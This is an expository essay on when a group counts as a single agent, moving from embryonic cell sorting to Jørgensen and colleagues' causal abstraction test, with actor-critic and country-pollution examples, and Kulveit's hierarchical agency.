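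Cell sorting reaches the same result from many starting arrangements, just as the tadpole's face does. But a difference in stickiness is enough to produce it. In 2005, Ramsey Foty and Malcolm Steinberg engineered cells that differed only in how much of one adhesion protein they made, and the stickier cells ended up on the inside. Reversing which cells are stickier should therefore reverse the layers, and the tissue should do nothing to restore the old order.

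Adhesion alone would not put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the right places, so sorting does not account for Levin's best cases. Newman and colleagues have a second category for such goal-directed processes, which evolved to run reliably in a particular way although physics does not make them inevitable. The formation of segments in a bird embryo is an example. Newman and colleagues do not count these processes as agency either, because the embryo has no choice about them, but they do count a sparrow's pursuit of a mate, because the sparrow could have done something else.

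Choice is hard to apply as a criterion for agency. Newman and colleagues require that an agent can respond to the same situation in more than one way, and they consider that this variation may be neither random nor fully determined. If so, every discovery about how an animal selects its response would seem to reduce its agency. Levin has the opposite problem because he treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he attributes some to any feedback system. Much of their disagreement about embryos therefore comes from their starting definitions.

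### When one agent is a good model of two

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a more exact test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They work on AI safety and are concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but their test applies to any group. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model that represents it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does.

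Like Kenton and colleagues, they give each variable a mechanism, which is the rule that determines its value. The method then relies on three definitions:

- A mechanism is an **agent** for a given utility function if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. In the main version, "rationally" means choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility, given what the others do.
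- It is a **non-trivial agent** if its behaviour also differs between at least two of those settings. This excludes things that count as agents only because their utility is constant.
- A simpler model is a **valid abstraction** if it gives the right probabilities both when nobody interferes and after every intervention that the two models have in common. It is a *strong* abstraction if every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model.

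The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The *actor* chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, and the state affects the chance of a reward. The *critic* predicts the reward for each action. The critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, so neither has the reward as its utility.

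Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads to it with probability 0.7. At first, state 1 yields a reward with probability 0.9, and state 0 yields one with probability 0.1. An experimenter then swaps the two reward probabilities.

| | Predicted reward for action 0 | Predicted reward for action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 | Action 1 |
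| After the swap | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 | Action 0 |

A model with no critic and a single agent that maximizes the reward makes the same choices as the two-part system, whatever the probabilities are. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction of the two-part system. Their result explains why the whole system acts to influence the state of the world, even though a standard analysis of each part's incentives suggests that neither part has any reason to.

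Two agents that share a goal can still behave differently from a single agent with that goal. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so a model that treats the pair as one agent is wrong. That model becomes correct if each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Philosophers call the general idea the *independence thesis*, which holds that rational members can form an irrational group and irrational members can form a rational one.

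### What fixed parts cannot add up to

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition about when a higher-level agent cannot emerge. Suppose the simpler model is a strong abstraction and S is one of its variables. Suppose also that the translation between the models preserves every detail of the inputs that S has in the simpler model, and that each part of S has a fixed mechanism, one that stays the same however the other mechanisms are set. Then the mechanism of S cannot adapt either, so S is not a non-trivial agent.

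The proof needs a condition that the proposition does not state, which is that the simpler model includes everything the parts respond to. As stated, the proposition seems to threaten any attempt to derive agents from atoms, since the laws that govern atoms never adapt. A small change to the actor-critic example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the actor reads the critic's two predictions as inputs and always takes the action with the higher prediction. The actor's mechanism is now fixed, but the system behaves exactly as before, and the model with a single adaptive agent still fits it.

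The proposition therefore safely rules out only an adaptive whole made of fixed parts, and only when the description includes all of the parts' inputs. It does not rule out ordinary learners. The atoms in a brain follow fixed laws, but their arrangement records past events, and we usually describe the person without listing that record. The proposition also does not require an agent's parts to be agents, since a mechanism may adapt without doing so rationally.

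### Countries as single agents

To measure how nearly a group acts as one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution, q, to allow. If Q is the pollution of all the countries together, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d differ between citizens. An intervention such as a tax reduces a by various amounts. The simpler model replaces all the citizens with five agents, one per country, whose utilities have the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how each one changes the countries' preferences, and the researchers then tested the model's predictions on 500 new interventions. They compared it with a baseline that assumes interventions have no effect.

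| How a country decides | Model's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Lets one random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first method was certain to fit, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives another utility of the same form. The median vote is more informative, because it was not guaranteed to look like a single agent's choice. The random dictator shows a limit of the measure. After each draw, the country behaves exactly like an agent with the chosen person's preferences, but it has no single set of preferences that lasts from draw to draw.

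The baseline is also weak. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might do just as well. The single-agent model can be accurate, but the results do not show how much of its accuracy comes from assuming agency.

### A theory for both levels at once

In the model of the countries, the citizens disappear once the countries become agents. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a theory that keeps both levels in view. He calls something a *superagent* if it helps to predict both the whole and its parts by treating them as agents. He makes three demands of a theory:

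- It should use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels.
- Its objects should represent something like goals and beliefs.

In his interview with AXRP, Kulveit says that game theory covers relations between agents on the same level, such as two people or two companies, but nothing comparable exists for relations between a whole and its parts. His main example is a cult whose members have lost some of their agency to the group. If asked, they would say they approve of what the cult does, so comparing their utility functions with the cult's would reveal no conflict. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging to the group makes each member more capable.

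Like Jørgensen and colleagues, Kulveit is mainly interested in AI. He expects that an AI system trained on conflicting instructions will contain something like competing parts, and he wants to specify precisely how such conflicts should be settled. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework meets his first demand, because the citizens and the countries are both agents with utilities. It meets the second less well. A cult that wants its members to be more loyal has a goal about the level below, and a model that has replaced the members cannot represent that goal.

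A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a small model of *collective intent*, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose that two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. Either person could have a reason to toss, for example to avoid being predictable. But if both toss, no utility function could make the pair's joint choice the single best one, because some definite pair of results would always be at least as good. So each person can have intent while the pair does not. The test is too generous in other cases, because two people who always choose heads would have collective intent even if they had never heard of each other.

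Another reader of Kulveit's post questioned whether dividing an agent into subagents explains anything. The reader thought that describing a human mind as a group of agents is possible but isn't very useful, and that the description is more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. The objection is reasonable whenever a single-agent model predicts the behaviour equally well. A model with subagents has to predict something that the single-agent model does not, and in the actor-critic system it does. If an experimenter freezes the critic's predictions and then swaps the rewards, the actor will keep choosing action 1, while a single agent that wanted the reward would switch to action 0.
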